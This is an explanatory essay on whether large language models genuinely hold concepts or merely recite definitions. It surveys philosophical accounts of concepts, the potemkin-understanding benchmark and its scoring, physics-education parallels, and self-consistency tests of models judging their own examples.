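# Do Language Models Have Integrated Concepts or Only Recite Definitions?

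## What having a concept involves, and what mere recitation would look like

Large language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text after being trained on enormous collections of writing. When a user asks what "inflation", "irony" or "natural selection" means, they usually give an answer that a teacher would accept. Computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about what that answer is evidence of. A person who can define a word well can normally use it too. The same may be true of a language model, or the model may have learned the wording of the definition and little else.

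A language model will define a haiku as a three-line poem with five syllables in the first line, seven in the second and five in the third. A person who has the concept can do much more than recite this definition. She can pick out the haiku on a page of short poems, and write a new one about a bus stop. If a haiku is missing a few words, she can fill the gap so that the syllable count is right. She can explain how a haiku differs from a limerick and, knowing only that a poem is a haiku, infer that it will fit on a postcard. She will also hesitate over borderline cases, such as English translations of Japanese haiku, which often have the wrong number of syllables.

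Examiners rarely check everything that having a concept involves. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain that examiners usually don't need to, because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, systematic ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will give that wrong definition and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. A few questions are therefore enough to expose the mistake.

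The formal definition of a keystone starts from all the strings of text that bear on a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f that marks each string x as valid or invalid. Call the correct interpretation c, and let H be the set of interpretations that people hold. A keystone is a minimal set of strings S such that if f belongs to H and f(x) = c(x) for every x in S, then f = c. A person who gets the keystone questions right must therefore have understood the concept. For people, a correct definition often serves as a keystone. The guarantee carries over to language models if the interpretations open to them are the same set H, but there is no obvious reason to assume this, since models learn from different material by a different process. A model that can go wrong in ways no person does might pass the keystone and still lack the concept.

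### What philosophers require

Philosophers disagree about what a concept is. *Concepts*, a survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (Margolis and Laurence 2023), describes one tradition that identifies concepts with abilities. On this view, the concept of a cat might be the ability to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. The philosopher Michael Dummett defended the view with a regress argument. He argued that if having a concept meant that an image or inner symbol came to mind, we would still have to explain what makes that symbol stand for cats. If the abilities view is right, the haiku-reader's list of skills is the concept, and a wide enough set of behavioural tests would settle whether a model has it. Critics answer that the view explains little about the mental processes behind the abilities and cannot easily explain how people can think an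 unlimited number of new thoughts. Most cognitive scientists instead treat concepts as mental representations, inner states that combine to make up thoughts, which makes a model's internal states relevant as well as its answers.

The British philosopher Gareth Evans proposed that anyone who can think "a is F" and "b is G" must also be able to think "a is G", a requirement philosophers call the generality constraint. For example, a reader who can think that one poem is a haiku and a second is a sonnet must be able to consider whether the first is a sonnet, if only to reject the idea. A thinker must therefore be able to use a concept outside the sentences in which they first met it. This requirement is awkward to test in language models because they can easily produce the sentence "the first poem is a sonnet". Better evidence is whether they also draw the right consequences, for instance that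 the poem would need fourteen lines.

Other philosophers hold inferential-role accounts, on which having a concept means mastering what follows from applying it and what would justify applying it. A man who calls his neighbour a bachelor and then asks after the neighbour's wife has missed one of those consequences. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, cite a strong version from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who tells mathematics students to practise the moves until they have mastered them rather than wait for an inner light to go on. They think this conflates competence, which is a property of behaviour, with understanding, which concerns how a mind is organised. We mostly see only a small part of anyone's behaviour, under routine conditions. When we credit someone with understanding, we are predicting that their competence will survive unfamiliar conditions,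 so erratic failure when conditions change counts as evidence against understanding.

According to the American philosopher Ruth Millikan, a thinker has a concept of something if they can keep track of it when it appears in different forms. A haiku may be printed as three lines, run together as one line in an email, or read aloud on the radio, and someone with the concept treats it as a haiku each time.

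None of these criteria requires the thinker to state a definition. People can sort cats and recombine thoughts without one, and they can draw the right conclusions without being able to list the rules behind them. An older view, the classical theory, held that concepts are built from definitions. On this view, the concept of a bachelor consisted of "unmarried" and "man", and applying it meant checking something against both. Margolis and Laurence report that attempts to find such definitions have a poor record. Philosophers long defined knowledge as justified true belief. Edmund Gettier challenged this in 1963, and they have not agreed on a replacement, though people still say who knows what without trouble. Psychologists add that people are quicker to agree that an apple is a fruit than that a plum is, which a checklist does not explain. Most people will also say that a dog altered by surgery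 to look like a raccoon is still a dog. In *Concepts*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rey (1998) writes that people arguably have the concept of water because they deal with H2O in certain ways and leave its definition to experts.

To test models, we can define some terms in ways that are neutral between these theories. A concept is knowledge that determines, across many contexts, what counts as an instance of something and what follows from being one. The date of Abraham Lincoln's birth is not a concept in this sense because it provides no general rule. A concept is integrated if a model uses the same knowledge, or coordinated knowledge, to define it, recognise and produce instances of it, correct mistakes about it and reason with it. Recitation is producing a correct definition from learned wording without being able to use the concept it defines.

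The word "coordinated" matters because human concepts may not be single things either. Margolis and Laurence describe pluralist theories on which quick sorting relies on a prototype (a summary of typical cases), while careful judgement relies on something closer to a small theory. Some pluralists treat these as parts of one concept. Others think a person has several concepts of a cat, and must then explain what makes them all concepts of cats. It would be odd to require language models to have unified concepts when people may not.

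The criteria above concern what a thinker can do and how its inner states are organised, so a system could meet them whether or not it is conscious. Finding that a model has an integrated concept of pain would not show that it feels pain, and finding that it merely recites definitions would not prove that it has no experiences. Someone who thinks real thought requires consciousness could accept every result about integration and still say that the model has only something that functions like a concept.

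### How a language model works

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its basic training task is to predict the next one. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, gives simple examples: after "the cat sat on the" comes "mat", and after "what is the capital of France?" comes "Paris". The model's output is a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities multiply to give the probability of a whole text:

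P(the, cat, sat) = P(the) × P(cat | the) × P(sat | the, cat)

The vertical bar means "given". To write, the program selects a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text. It produces both a definition of the haiku and a haiku in this way.

Earlier programs called n-gram models estimated such probabilities by counting how often short runs of words occurred. As Schüle points out, the number of possible sequences grows quickly with length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words there are 10^50 possible sequences of ten words, so n-gram models typically used only about the previous three words. Modern models replace the table of counts with a neural network, a very large calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a procedure compares the network's prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the weights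 to reduce the error. The finished network can assign sensible probabilities to sequences that never occurred in its training text. This is one reason why the phrase "it only predicts the next word" settles less than it seems to. It describes the network's task but not how the network performs it.

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list, partly by bringing in information from earlier tokens, so "play" has different numbers in "the children play" and in "theatrical play". The numbers a model computes while processing a text are its activations. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that stands for something, such as a place, a disease or a language. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) discuss a feature in Anthropic's Claude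 3 Sonnet that responds to many descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages, and to pictures of it. They present this feature as a counterpart of the tracking Millikan describes.

### Why training could lead either way

Language models are trained to predict text, a task that does not explicitly require them to form concepts. For example, definitions of the haiku appear in nearly the same words in many textbooks and web pages, so a model can predict them well by storing the phrase, even if it cannot count syllables.

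In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the sceptical view of language models its best-known name ("stochastic" means governed by chance). They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities and without any reference to meaning. They argued that a language pairs forms with meanings and that the training data contain only the forms. They also noted that models had done well on tests of language understanding by exploiting accidental cues, as other researchers showed by removing the cues. A model that sorted, wrote and repaired haiku without error would clearly be doing more than reciting a definition, but Bender and colleagues could still deny that its words had any meaning for it, because their objection concerns what a model can learn from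 text alone.

But the same training task can also reward knowledge that applies more widely. Training text contains haiku, definitions of haiku, bad haiku, complaints about bad haiku, and corrections. Knowledge that helps to predict all of these may reduce the error more than a separate stock of phrases for each. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever argues that a program needs some grasp of the facts, lies and motives in a detective story to predict the culprit's name reliably. Queloz and Beckmann, who relate this example, agree that prediction, compression and understanding are closely connected, but they don't equate them. A stenographer could greatly shorten a catalogue of planetary observations by abbreviating common words, without learning anything about the planets.

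Neel Nanda and colleagues watched a small network move from memorised answers to a general method. They trained a one-layer model on addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around as hours do on a clock, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. As Beckmann and Queloz recount, the model soon got every training sum right but still failed on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. The researchers then found a circuit, meaning a set of components that together carry out one procedure, which converted the numbers into rotations around a circle and added the angles. By switching off either the circuit or everything else, they could measure how well the model did with only its memorised answers or only the general method.

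This sudden improvement, which researchers call grokking, is good evidence that training can produce a general procedure even when a table of answers would have fit the training set. It is weaker evidence about "haiku". Grokking occurred in these experiments only when training also penalised large weights, which discouraged storing every sum. A commercial model can store many memorised phrases, and may keep them even after it has learned something better. Poetry also has no formula as simple as adding angles.

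### Three hypotheses and what they predict

If a model only recites, its definition of a concept is unrelated to its use of that concept, and it uses the concept correctly only in cases that resemble its training text. If it has one integrated concept, the same knowledge guides both the definition and the use. A third possibility is that several mechanisms, some general and some shallow, work side by side and are only partly coordinated, which Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix". The answer may differ between models, and between concepts within a model.

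| Kind of evidence | Recitation only | One integrated concept | Partly coordinated mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use after a correct definition | Near chance, except on familiar examples | Mostly right | Better than chance, but uneven from task to task |
| Judgement of the model's own examples | Little better than chance | Steady agreement | Agreement on some concepts, contradiction on others |
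| Unfamiliar formats | Sharp loss of accuracy | Little change | Losses that depend on the format |
| Training on a new definition | The model repeats it and its use stays the same | Use changes to match | Some uses change and others don't |
| Alteration of an internal feature | Defining and using change separately | Defining, recognising and producing change together | Some of these change together |

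Real results will be harder to interpret than the table suggests. A model could have an integrated concept that is wrong, like the person who believes a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables. Its answers would be consistent but incorrect, so researchers need to measure consistency and correctness separately. A model might also have the right concept but lack a skill the task requires. Because it receives text as tokens, which do not line up neatly with syllables, it could apply the rule for a haiku faithfully and still miscount. Similarly, a person can know exactly what a sonnet is and still write bad ones. A failure to produce a haiku is therefore stronger evidence of recitation if the model can count syllables in other settings.

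Almost any uneven set of scores will fit the hypothesis of partly coordinated mechanisms, so the hypothesis is informative only if its supporters say in advance which tasks share a mechanism and should therefore fail together.

Evidence from inside a model needs similar care. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish between an internal state that carries information, one that carries it in a form the rest of the system could use, and one that the system does use. For example, the signals that leave the retina contain information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process them further before that information is in a usable form. A rat's brain might hold details about the texture of a maze's walls in a usable form, but the rat might not use them to search for food. Likewise, a researcher who can read "this poem is a haiku" off a model's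 activations has shown that the information is present, which all three hypotheses allow. To tell the hypotheses apart, she has to alter that state and see how this affects the model's definition of a haiku, its sorting of poems and the haiku it writes.

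## Tests that ask a model to define a concept and then apply it

A researcher can test whether a model only recites a definition by asking for the definition, checking it, and then setting tasks that require the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues built a benchmark, a standard set of graded questions, on this plan. When a model defines a concept correctly but fails to apply it, they call the failure a "potemkin", after Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

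Their theory builds on the keystone S, on which a person's interpretation f can match the correct one, c, only if it matches c everywhere. (In the original notation, c is f* and the human set H is F_h, and an interpretation gives 1 for "valid" and 0 for "invalid".) A language model has potemkin understanding when its interpretation passes the same test and is still wrong:

f(x) = c(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ c

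Each string on which the model's f disagrees with c is a potemkin.

A single potemkin shows that a model can misunderstand the concept in a way that people don't, because no interpretation in H is right on the keystone and wrong elsewhere. A model that scores 95% on a random sample of questions from a school exam should score about 95% on another sample from the same exam. When a person gets that score, we usually infer more, for instance that she can use the material outside the exam. That inference is safe for a model only if the model has no potemkins.

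### A word that doesn't rhyme

In the best-known example, Mancoridis and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, what an ABAB rhyming scheme is. It answered correctly that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then asked it to fill in the last word of the third line of a four-line poem. The other lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost", so the missing word had to rhyme with "out". GPT-4o chose "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it answered no.

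Let x₁ be the definition and x₂ the poem with "soft" in the gap. GPT-4o offered both as valid, so f(x₁) = f(x₂) = 1, but the correct values are c(x₁) = 1 and c(x₂) = 0. If the definition is a keystone, x₂ is a potemkin. GPT-4o's answer to the final question rules out the possibility that it simply thought "soft" rhymes with "out". Someone learning English might make that mistake after defining the scheme correctly, but they would then have answered yes to the final question.

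"Soft" nearly rhymes with "frost" and "lost", so GPT-4o may have matched the sound of the wrong lines. A person in a hurry could do this too, and notice on rereading. The framework doesn't account for such slips because it treats an interpretation as a fixed function with one verdict per string. A model selects its words partly by chance and might complete the poem correctly on a second attempt, so one wrong answer isn't enough to tell a slip from a lasting gap in what the model can do.

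Some other examples are harder to excuse. GPT-4o defined a haiku correctly, but when asked to complete a first line ending in "man", it supplied "Old". The line then has two syllables instead of the required five, a large error even for a model that receives text as tokens. GPT-4o also stated the triangle inequality, which says that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third. It then proposed a third side of 4 for a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, although 2 and 4 add up to only 6. Alibaba's Qwen2-VL defined the sunk cost fallacy as continuing with something only because of what one has already invested in it, but its example was a person who doesn't want to waste any more time on an argument, which is close to the opposite.

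### How the benchmark works

The benchmark covers 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and 11 psychological biases. They range from familiar concepts, such as analogy and the zero-sum game, to obscure ones, such as accismus (pretending to refuse something one wants). Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define every concept. They graded the 224 definitions themselves and accepted 94.2%. They counted a model's answers on three further tasks only for the concepts it had defined correctly.

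In the classification task, the model had to decide whether an example fit the concept. For each literary technique, the researchers prepared five true and five false examples, some from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples. For the biases, the researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each post showed a given bias, and the researchers treated the majority view as correct.

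In the generation task, the model had to produce an example of the concept that met extra conditions. It might have to write a piece about friendship that used a particular literary technique, contained dialogue and included the word "gravity". In game theory, it might have to construct a payoff matrix with a set number of Pareto-optimal outcomes. A payoff matrix shows what each player receives for each combination of moves, and an outcome is Pareto-optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse. These conditions make it hard to succeed by copying an example from the training text.

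In the editing task, the model had to change something so that it became, or stopped being, an instance of the concept. The model might fill a gap in a haiku, alter a game so that it had a certain kind of equilibrium, or add a line to a Reddit post to introduce or remove a bias.

Mancoridis and colleagues give a total of 3,159 labelled items, although their counts for the separate tasks do not quite add up to this figure. They report the results as potemkin rates, and one detail of the calculation is easy to miss. Someone who guesses on a yes-or-no question will be wrong half the time, so for classification they double the share of wrong answers:

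potemkin rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy)

The classification rate is twice the share of wrong answers, so guessing gives a rate of 1 and perfect performance a rate of 0. The overall classification rate of 0.55 means that models got 27.5% of the questions wrong. The generation and editing rates are the actual shares of wrong answers, so halving them too would give a failure rate of 20% when models failed 40% of those tasks.

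| Model | Classification: potemkin rate | Classification: wrong answers | Generation: wrong answers | Editing: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
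| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 0.55 | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

The standard errors, which measure the uncertainty due to limited samples, confirm that only the classification column is doubled. GPT-4o's rate for generating examples in game theory is 0.78 with a standard error of 0.14, the values that seven wrong answers out of nine would give. In the conference proceedings, Mancoridis and colleagues report an overall classification rate of 0.44 for the same seven model scores, but those scores average 0.55, so 0.44 looks like an error.

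### What the scores can support

These results are hard to explain as pure recitation. A model that knew only the wording of a definition would rarely produce a valid game on request, yet models succeeded in 60% of the generation tasks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 77%. But models also failed far more often than we would expect if the knowledge behind a correct definition reliably guided how they applied the concept.

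The failures are also uneven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when it wrote or edited examples of psychological biases, but it misjudged 31% of the Reddit posts. Gemini 2.0 Flash got 18% of the classification questions in game theory wrong and failed every generation task there. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified 9% of the games, the best result of any model, but failed 63% of the time when it had to construct one. Partly coordinated mechanisms would produce this pattern, but it could also arise because some tasks demand much more than the concept.

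The generation task is especially open to that worry. A model might understand Pareto optimality but lose track of the numbers while building a matrix with exactly four Pareto-optimal outcomes. Some prompts also seem impossible to satisfy if taken literally. They asked for a symmetric game, in which payoffs depend on the moves and not on who makes them, but also required that no number appear twice across both players' payoffs. When both players in a symmetric game make the same move, they receive the same payoff, so at least one number must repeat.

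The samples are small as well. In the generation task, each model produced one example per concept, so its game theory score is based on at most nine answers, and each answer changes the score by at least 11 percentage points. In the editing task, 630 of the 791 answers concern game theory, so the overall editing rate mostly measures how well models alter games.

The answer key for the biases is debatable. In one of the Reddit posts, a 19-year-old worries because his girlfriend guards her phone and rarely talks about herself. The psychologists had to decide whether he shows "naive cynicism", the assumption that other people act from selfish motives. Reasonable people could disagree, and under majority voting a two-to-one split counts as much as a unanimous verdict. Doubling the error rate also assumes that a guesser would score 50%, which isn't guaranteed because the researchers did not sort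 the posts into equal numbers of true and false cases. Models had their highest classification rates on the biases, up to 0.82, and some of the errors behind those rates may be reasonable disagreements with the label.

Mancoridis and colleagues also considered the objection that one correct definition is too weak a test. A teacher, for example, might want to see a student apply the quadratic formula a few times before crediting her with understanding it. They simulated stricter keystones, which required the definition and up to four correct classifications, and counted a concept as understood if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. Stricter keystones raised the models' scores only modestly. But the ten-question standard is severe, since someone who is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

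The 94.2% figure may overstate how well models know even the definitions. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models can tell correct definitions from altered ones. The models could spot a term in the wrong context, but they often missed that a definition was incomplete, and they rejected some correct definitions after inventing faults in them. A model that can write a good definition may therefore fail to recognise one.

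### Whether people who can define a concept can use it

The framework depends on the claim that a definition is a keystone for people. Mancoridis and colleagues say they have "faith" that this holds for haiku. In the conference version, they describe a more cautious standard, in which a person should define a haiku and also give a few examples, but the main benchmark requires only the definition.

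Research on physics teaching gives strong reasons for doubt. *Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) introduced a multiple-choice test that makes students choose between Newton's account of force and common-sense alternatives, without difficult calculations. Most physics professors at first thought the questions too trivial to be informative, then were shocked by how badly their students did. Among 612 students in regular high-school courses in Arizona, the average score rose from 27% before the course to 48% after it. Among 139 students at Arizona State University, the average rose from 52% to 63%. Hestenes and colleagues put the threshold for thinking in Newton's terms at about 80%.

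Many physics students can state Newton's third law, that two interacting bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other, without fully understanding it. In a typical university physics course, nearly 80% of the students could state the law at the beginning, but fewer than 15% showed a full understanding of it on the Force Concept Inventory at the end. Many students think the bigger or more active body exerts the greater force, so that a truck pushes harder on a small car than the car pushes back. Hestenes and colleagues call this the dominance principle and found that even some physics graduate students held it.

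They also interviewed 16 graduate students about buoyancy and judged that only two really understood it. About a third of the others could state Archimedes' principle (the upward force on a body in a fluid equals the weight of the fluid it displaces) but did not know that the force comes from a difference in pressure. This is weaker evidence, because a student could use the principle to calculate correctly without knowing what causes the force.

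Some people, then, can state Newton's third law correctly but misapply it to collisions. The statement is therefore not a keystone, and people can show the pattern that was supposed to be peculiar to models. In an earlier study, *The initial knowledge state of college physics students*, Halloun and Hestenes (1985) found that conventional teaching changed students' common-sense beliefs about motion very little.

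However, the same research partly supports Mancoridis and colleagues, who claim that people misunderstand concepts in a few structured ways. For example, anyone who knows that a student believes the dominance principle can predict her wrong answers, but no comparable rule predicts that GPT-4o will complete a five-syllable line with "Old". Hestenes and colleagues also thought that no single question could establish understanding. They relied on a consistent pattern across the whole Inventory, which is closer to a real keystone.

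Yet human mistakes are not always consistent either. *The role of competing knowledge structures in undermining learning* followed students through a semester of physics with tests and interviews. If a question about Newton's third law contained words that reminded students of the second law, they were more likely to add up forces even when this was the wrong method. Teaching removed some of the students' naive ideas but may have strengthened this inconsistent mistake. A change of wording can thus change which knowledge a person applies, and researchers often treat the same sensitivity in a language model as a sign that it lacks the concept.

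The gap between people's ability to define a concept and their ability to apply it may be wider in physics than in many other subjects. Students have spent years pushing and pulling things, and this supports mistaken beliefs about force. Few people have equally entrenched mistaken beliefs about haiku. A correct definition might be a fairly good sign that a person can use the concept when it is a literary form, but a poor sign when it is a mixed-strategy equilibrium.

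Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how often people fail the same tasks, so the models' 40% failure rate cannot show that models are worse than people at applying concepts they can define. Testing this would require giving people the same 32 concepts, keeping those who define them correctly, and setting them the same tasks. The researchers argue that the tasks are not too hard for people, but they support this with model errors chosen because people would not normally make them. These examples show that some errors are strange, but not how many. People may well fail less often on haiku, but many who can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium would struggle to construct one that meets given requirements.

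### Stating a principle and acting on it

The seven models in the benchmark date from 2024 and early 2025. Mancoridis and colleagues have published their data, so others could run the tests on current models, but it seems no one has published such a retest. Several studies from 2026 test newer models on the related question of whether a model that states the right principle also acts on it.

*InvestPhilBench* (Chen and Qu, 2026) tests whether models can reproduce and apply the methods of well-known investors. It represents each method as a series of "gates" that an investment must pass. The first gate in Warren Buffett's method is whether he understands the business. Pharmaceutical companies fail this gate, so the analysis should stop there. A model that goes on to discuss the company's share price has not followed Buffett's method, even if it writes fluently about him.

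Chen and Qu asked four models 188 questions and gave each answer a composite score for qualities including the order of the gates, the sources cited and how well it captured the investor's own terms. They also calculated a stricter score for each gate. An answer received zero for a gate it did not mention. For a gate it did mention, the score was the average of three parts: naming the gate, giving the right verdict and citing the required details.

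On the gate-by-gate score, the leading models reached about 0.77 when they had to reconstruct an investor's method, but only 0.57 to 0.62 when they had to apply it to a new case. On the composite score, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no such gap, with 0.93 out of 1 for reconstruction and 0.95 for application. The two scores probably differ because the composite rewards answers that sound like the investor.

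This suggests a gap between describing a method and following it, but Chen and Qu call their comparison preliminary. They used only 16 application questions, and different AI judges graded different models, so a lenient judge could raise a model's score. They estimated how well human experts would do but did not test any. Their gate-by-gate score also penalises an answer that reaches the right decision without mentioning every gate. This is a drawback in a test of whether models can use a concept, since people often apply one without spelling out its parts.

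Singh (2026), in *Scaffolding the Strategist*, more directly separated stating a concept from applying it. He used the economist Harold Hotelling's 1929 model of competition, in which two firms choose where to locate and then what to charge. In one of Singh's versions, two cafés compete for tourists who dislike walking. If the inconvenience grows with the square of the distance, the cafés should move as far apart as possible. Most people would expect both to settle near the centre, so answering the questions takes more than a familiar intuition about markets.

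Singh tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini is a reasoning model, trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Each model answered eight questions in three wordings and five prompt styles, with three repetitions of each combination, for a total of 720 answers across both models. Another model, GPT-5.2, graded the answers. To check its grading, Singh graded 180 of them himself and gave the same score in 176 cases.

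Three of the questions required models to work backwards from market data, for example to infer a rival's costs from its prices. For these questions, the grader recorded separately whether an answer identified the right principle and whether it applied it. With one style of prompt, the model had to state its principles, derive predictions, and then decide. Each row below covers 27 answers.

| Model and prompt | Right principle stated | Principle carried out | Gap, as listed by Singh |
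|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, plain prompt | 29.6% | 0% | 29.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, three-stage prompt | 33.3% | 3.7% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, plain prompt | 37.0% | 18.5% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, three-stage prompt | 25.9% | 25.9% | 14.8% |

GPT-4.1-mini applied the principle in only one of its 135 answers to these questions across all five prompt styles. But it also failed to state the right principle about 70% of the time, so this is not a clear case of knowing a principle without applying it. The models in the potemkin benchmark, by contrast, nearly always gave the right definition.

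Singh writes that the three-stage prompt fully closed the gap for GPT-5-mini. Seven of the 27 answers stated the principle correctly and seven carried it out, but his gap column still lists 14.8%, or four answers. These figures are consistent if the column counts answers that stated the principle and then failed to carry it out. In that case, only three answers did both, and four carried out the principle without stating it correctly. Stating and doing would then often have occurred in different answers, despite the equal totals. Part of the apparent improvement also comes from a fall in correct statements, from ten to seven. All 27 answers come from only three questions, so none of these differences is very secure.

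Surprisingly, the order reversed on another of the eight questions, where the models had to work out from market shares whether the cost of travel rose in proportion to distance or to its square. GPT-4.1-mini averaged 8.61 out of 10, while GPT-5-mini, the reasoning model, averaged only 4.22. According to Singh, GPT-5-mini tended to make the right comparison in its working and then give the wrong kind of cost as its answer.

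A researcher can also judge a model's actions by its own beliefs. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares what a model earns in a strategic game with what it would earn by responding in the best way to its belief about the game. Models earned less than their beliefs would have allowed, even when they had stated those beliefs. One advantage over a fixed answer key is that a model with a mistaken belief can still score well if it acts consistently on it. The comparison needs only the belief and the earnings, so it doesn't depend on which internal state guides the model's choices.

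Some failures to apply a concept occur because the model loses track of details along the way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a "knowing-doing gap" in which a model writes an algorithm but makes mistakes when it carries out the steps itself, which tend to appear as the values of variables change. Similarly, when a model plays a board game against itself, pieces may appear or vanish between moves. Running the algorithm as an ordinary computer program avoids the problem, so the algorithm can be sound even when the model cannot follow it. Researchers could try this on the game theory tasks of Mancoridis and colleagues by giving the model a program to keep track of the payoffs. If the model still built the wrong game, losing track of the payoffs would be a much less likely explanation.

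## Tests that ask a model to judge its own examples

GPT-4o used "soft" to complete a rhyme for "out" and then denied that the two words rhyme. An observer can see that these answers contradict each other without knowing which is right. Researchers test for such contradictions by asking a model to produce an example of a concept, then showing the same model the example in a fresh conversation and asking whether it is one. If the model says no, either the example or the verdict was wrong, so the model applied the concept inconsistently.

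Unlike the define-then-use benchmark, this test needs no answer key, so researchers can run it on any concept a model can name. But it cannot detect a mistake the model makes both when it writes an example and when it judges that example.

In *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026), a model counts as consistent if it can produce all the responses it considers valid and no others. For a prompt x, let v(y) = 1 if the model considers the response y valid, and let p(y | x) be the probability that it writes y. Then:

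p(y | x) > 0 if and only if v(y) = 1

Self-judging tests check only whether the model accepts what it writes, which is half of this condition. *RankAlign* (2025) objects to this restriction and argues that what a model produces should agree with how it judges across all candidate answers. For example, a model without the concept of a slant rhyme could pass a self-judging test by offering the same memorised pair of words every time and accepting it, even if it misjudged every pair it had not memorised.

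In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) reported that ChatGPT gave 15 as the answer to 7 + 8, but replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. They pointed out that a model that approves everything would never contradict itself in this way, which is another flaw in the simplest version of the test. To fix this, they asked in some tasks for both correct and deliberately incorrect answers, so that a model that always approved would agree with itself only half the time. In others, the model had to choose between its own answer and an alternative, in random order. GPT-4 was consistent in 76% of cases overall and 95% on general knowledge questions.

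Some of the inconsistencies had little to do with concepts. In one example, a model had to change one number in 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 to make the total 52. It proposed 4 × 7 + 3 × 11, which is 61, and correctly rejected this answer on review. Changing the 4 to a 1 would have worked. Finding a solution is often harder than checking one, so a model can fail this test even if it understands addition.

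### Incoherence in the potemkin study

Mancoridis and colleagues wanted to know why models failed their benchmark, so they asked the models to judge their own examples. A model might have a slightly wrong concept that it applies consistently, or it might have conflicting notions of the same concept.

The researchers asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each of the 32 concepts, which produced 2,880 texts. In separate queries, they then asked each model whether each of its own texts was an instance of the concept. The incoherence score is twice the share of answers that contradict what the model was trying to write. A model that always said yes would be wrong about all its non-examples and score 1, the same as guessing at random.

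The table gives these scores beside those from a second, automated procedure, described below. The percentages are the rates before doubling.

| Model | Incoherence | Contradictory verdicts | Automated "lower bound" | Unexpected grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 32% | 0.46 | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 30.5% | 0.36 | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.19 | 9.5% | 0.82 | 41% |
| o1-mini | 0.16 | 8% | 0.66 | 33% |
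| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 6.5% | 0.38 | 19% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.13 | 6.5% | 0.82 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 | 4.5% | 0.86 | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 2% | 0.50 | 25% |
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 1.5% | 0.66 | 33% |
| Overall | 0.22 | 11% | 0.62 | 31% |

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models contain conflicting representations of the same idea. This describes GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet well, but the other seven models average 0.11, or about one contradiction in 18 verdicts. DeepSeek-V3 misclassified 28.5% of the examples in the main benchmark but contradicted itself on only 6.5% of its own examples. It might have applied the same wrong ideas consistently, but the self-judging test was also easier because the model could choose simple examples.

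DeepSeek-R1 never contradicted itself about the psychological biases, although it had disagreed with the psychologists on 41% of their verdicts about Reddit posts. Its notion of these biases may be coherent but different from the psychologists'. Invented examples of a bias may also be clearer than real people's complaints about their partners.

In game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an incoherence score of 1.04, slightly worse than guessing, although it correctly judged 79% of the games in the main benchmark. So it could often recognise these concepts in games written by people but not in its own. The published scores combine the examples it rejected with the non-examples it accepted, so it is hard to tell whether its games or its verdicts were wrong.

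### The automated "lower bound"

The second procedure starts with questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. When a model answered one correctly, Mancoridis and colleagues asked it to write five more questions about the same concept, answer them, and then grade its answers. Because models may approve whatever they are shown, the researchers also told the model to introduce a subtle error into its answers and had it grade the altered versions. The grade differed from the expected one in 31% of cases, which the researchers doubled to get a potemkin rate of 0.62.

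In the published example, Claude wrote a question about two people at a family reunion. One person's father and the other's mother had grandfathers who were brothers. Claude answered that the two people were third cousins, then graded that answer as wrong. The answer was right, because the two people share great-great-grandparents.

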